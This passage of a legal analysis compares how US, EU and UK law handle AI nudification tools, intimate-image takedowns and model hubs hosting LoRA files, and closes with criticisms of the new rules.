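The Take It Down Act's removal duty is separate from the crimes it creates, according to the Congressional Research Service. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

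The duty applies to services that mainly carry users' content, and to those that regularly publish or host NCII. Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder* advises any site with user uploads to assume it is covered. Civitai almost certainly is, and Hugging Face probably is too. But because the duty concerns images, a woman can demand that a host remove a nudified picture of her from a model's page, but not that it remove the LoRA that made the picture. A model also doesn't count as an identical copy of a picture just because it could generate that picture again.

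The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore takedown requests or offer no way to make them. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can use it after 48 hours. The Record reported that the agency also wrote to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta and X. None of the 15 is a specialist model hub.

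Soon after the deadline, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. In its template letter, the FTC states that staff have reason to believe each site is a covered platform that has failed to comply. This use of the Act is clever but limited, because a nudification site could satisfy the removal duty by adding a request form and answering requests promptly, and still generate nude images of anyone whose photograph a customer uploads.

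### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of content that someone else provided. This gives a hub a strong defence when a victim sues over a stored LoRA, because the uploader provided the file. The section overrides conflicting state laws but does not affect federal criminal law.

The defence is weaker when the hub generates the picture. The law does not protect a company that is partly responsible for creating the content, and here the user supplies only a short prompt while the hub's model produces the image. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law might not protect material an AI generates, but the court did not decide the question. A nudification service is therefore more exposed to state laws than a hub that only stores the model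 the service uses.

Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree on whether it covers state laws on a person's likeness. The Third Circuit has held that it does, while the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, has held that it does not. Whether someone can sue a hub over a LoRA of their face may therefore depend on where they sue. Nelson Mullins expects companies to challenge the Take It Down Act under Section 230 and the First Amendment.

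### Hosts in Europe

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content its users upload unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. It must give people an easy way to report content electronically, and a sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge. It must also give reasons when it removes something. Governments may not require it to monitor everything its users upload.

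The rules cover files as well as pictures, because a file that is unlawful to supply can count as illegal content. In July 2025, Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links to models. A report of this kind could end Hugging Face's protection for any listed model that broke European law.

According to Stanciuc, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the same Act to require Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta to explain how nudification apps reach people through their services and what the companies have done about it.

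Britain's Online Safety Act requires hosts to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly once they know of it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. If possessing a CSAM generator is a crime, a host that stores one has to treat the file much like an illegal picture.

### One LoRA under three legal systems

Suppose a hobbyist uploads a LoRA that reproduces a named actress. The sample pictures show her clothed, and the description gives no purpose.

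In the United States, the uploader has not broken the Take It Down Act, because the page contains no intimate picture, and the Act does not require the hub to remove the file. The actress may have a claim under a state likeness law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would suit her case best, if she can identify the uploader and sue there. Section 230 might still protect the hub.

In the EU, the ban is a weak basis for a complaint about a LoRA file. The file may not count as an AI system, sharing it may not count as a commercial activity, and its maker has stated no forbidden purpose. A regulator could argue that sexual use is foreseeable, especially if the base model already generates nudity, but it would also have to show that the file is an AI system and that sharing it is a commercial activity.

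Data protection law gives the actress a better argument. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took the view that a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice contains personal data. The same reasoning should apply to a model that imitates a face. She could demand that the uploader erase the file, and she could report it to the hub as illegal content. The hub would then have to decide whether to remove it, and might keep it if the uploader could plausibly defend it as satire or art.

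The outcome in the UK is similar. The file was not made to generate CSAM, and it does not undress anyone in a photograph. Prosecutors could charge the uploader with assisting the crime of creating intimate images, but they would have to prove that the uploader believed someone would commit it. British data protection law, which is close to the EU's, would again be the actress's most direct route.

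Small changes to the facts would matter more than which country's law applied. If the uploader added a realistic nude sample picture, publishing it could be a crime in the US and the UK, and the American 48-hour duty would apply to it. If the hub let visitors run the LoRA in their browsers, the hub would need safeguards under the EU ban. If the LoRA showed a child and its description advertised sexual use, the British offence for CSAM generators would fit closely.

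### Objections to these laws

Critics of the Take It Down Act fear that platforms will remove lawful pictures, because a platform risks a fine for wrongly keeping an image but is protected from liability if it removes one in good faith. ZwillGen notes that platforms must follow the removal process even if the material later turns out to be lawful. Someone could therefore maliciously report an adult performer's own pictures, and the Act does not guarantee the performer an appeal.

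Quick removal is justified because a victim cannot wait weeks for a ruling while strangers copy the picture. But this usual defence of the law does not justify the lack of an appeal. The Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to let users contest a removal, and Congress could add a similar right without extending the 48-hour deadline.

The EU ban raises a different concern about expression. It has no exception for satire or public interest, so a realistic nude deepfake of a president needs the president's consent. The regulation's justification is that the restriction is narrow, since cartoons, invented people and consensual images remain lawful. This is persuasive for the ban's direct effects, but its indirect effects could be wider, because a cautious developer may block all nudity, including lawful adult material.

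EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban into an unrelated reform although the AI Act already had a process for reviewing its list of banned practices. It adds that companies can still export systems that are illegal to sell within the EU. Parliament's co-negotiator Michael McNamara defended the ban by saying that victims had long been left to seek a remedy after the fact: "Now we are stopping it at source" (quoted in Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). That claim is too strong, because a European company could still sell a nudification tool to customers abroad who use it on anyone, including Europeans.

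National authorities have to do most of the enforcement. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

Even a well-prepared authority will struggle to fine an anonymous uploader or a company with no assets in Europe. It can instead put pressure on the companies they depend on, as the Commission did with app stores and Australia's regulator did with Hugging Face. US authorities also took sites offline by seizing their domain names, without waiting for a conviction. These methods work against services that need customers to find them, but do little about files that people have already downloaded.
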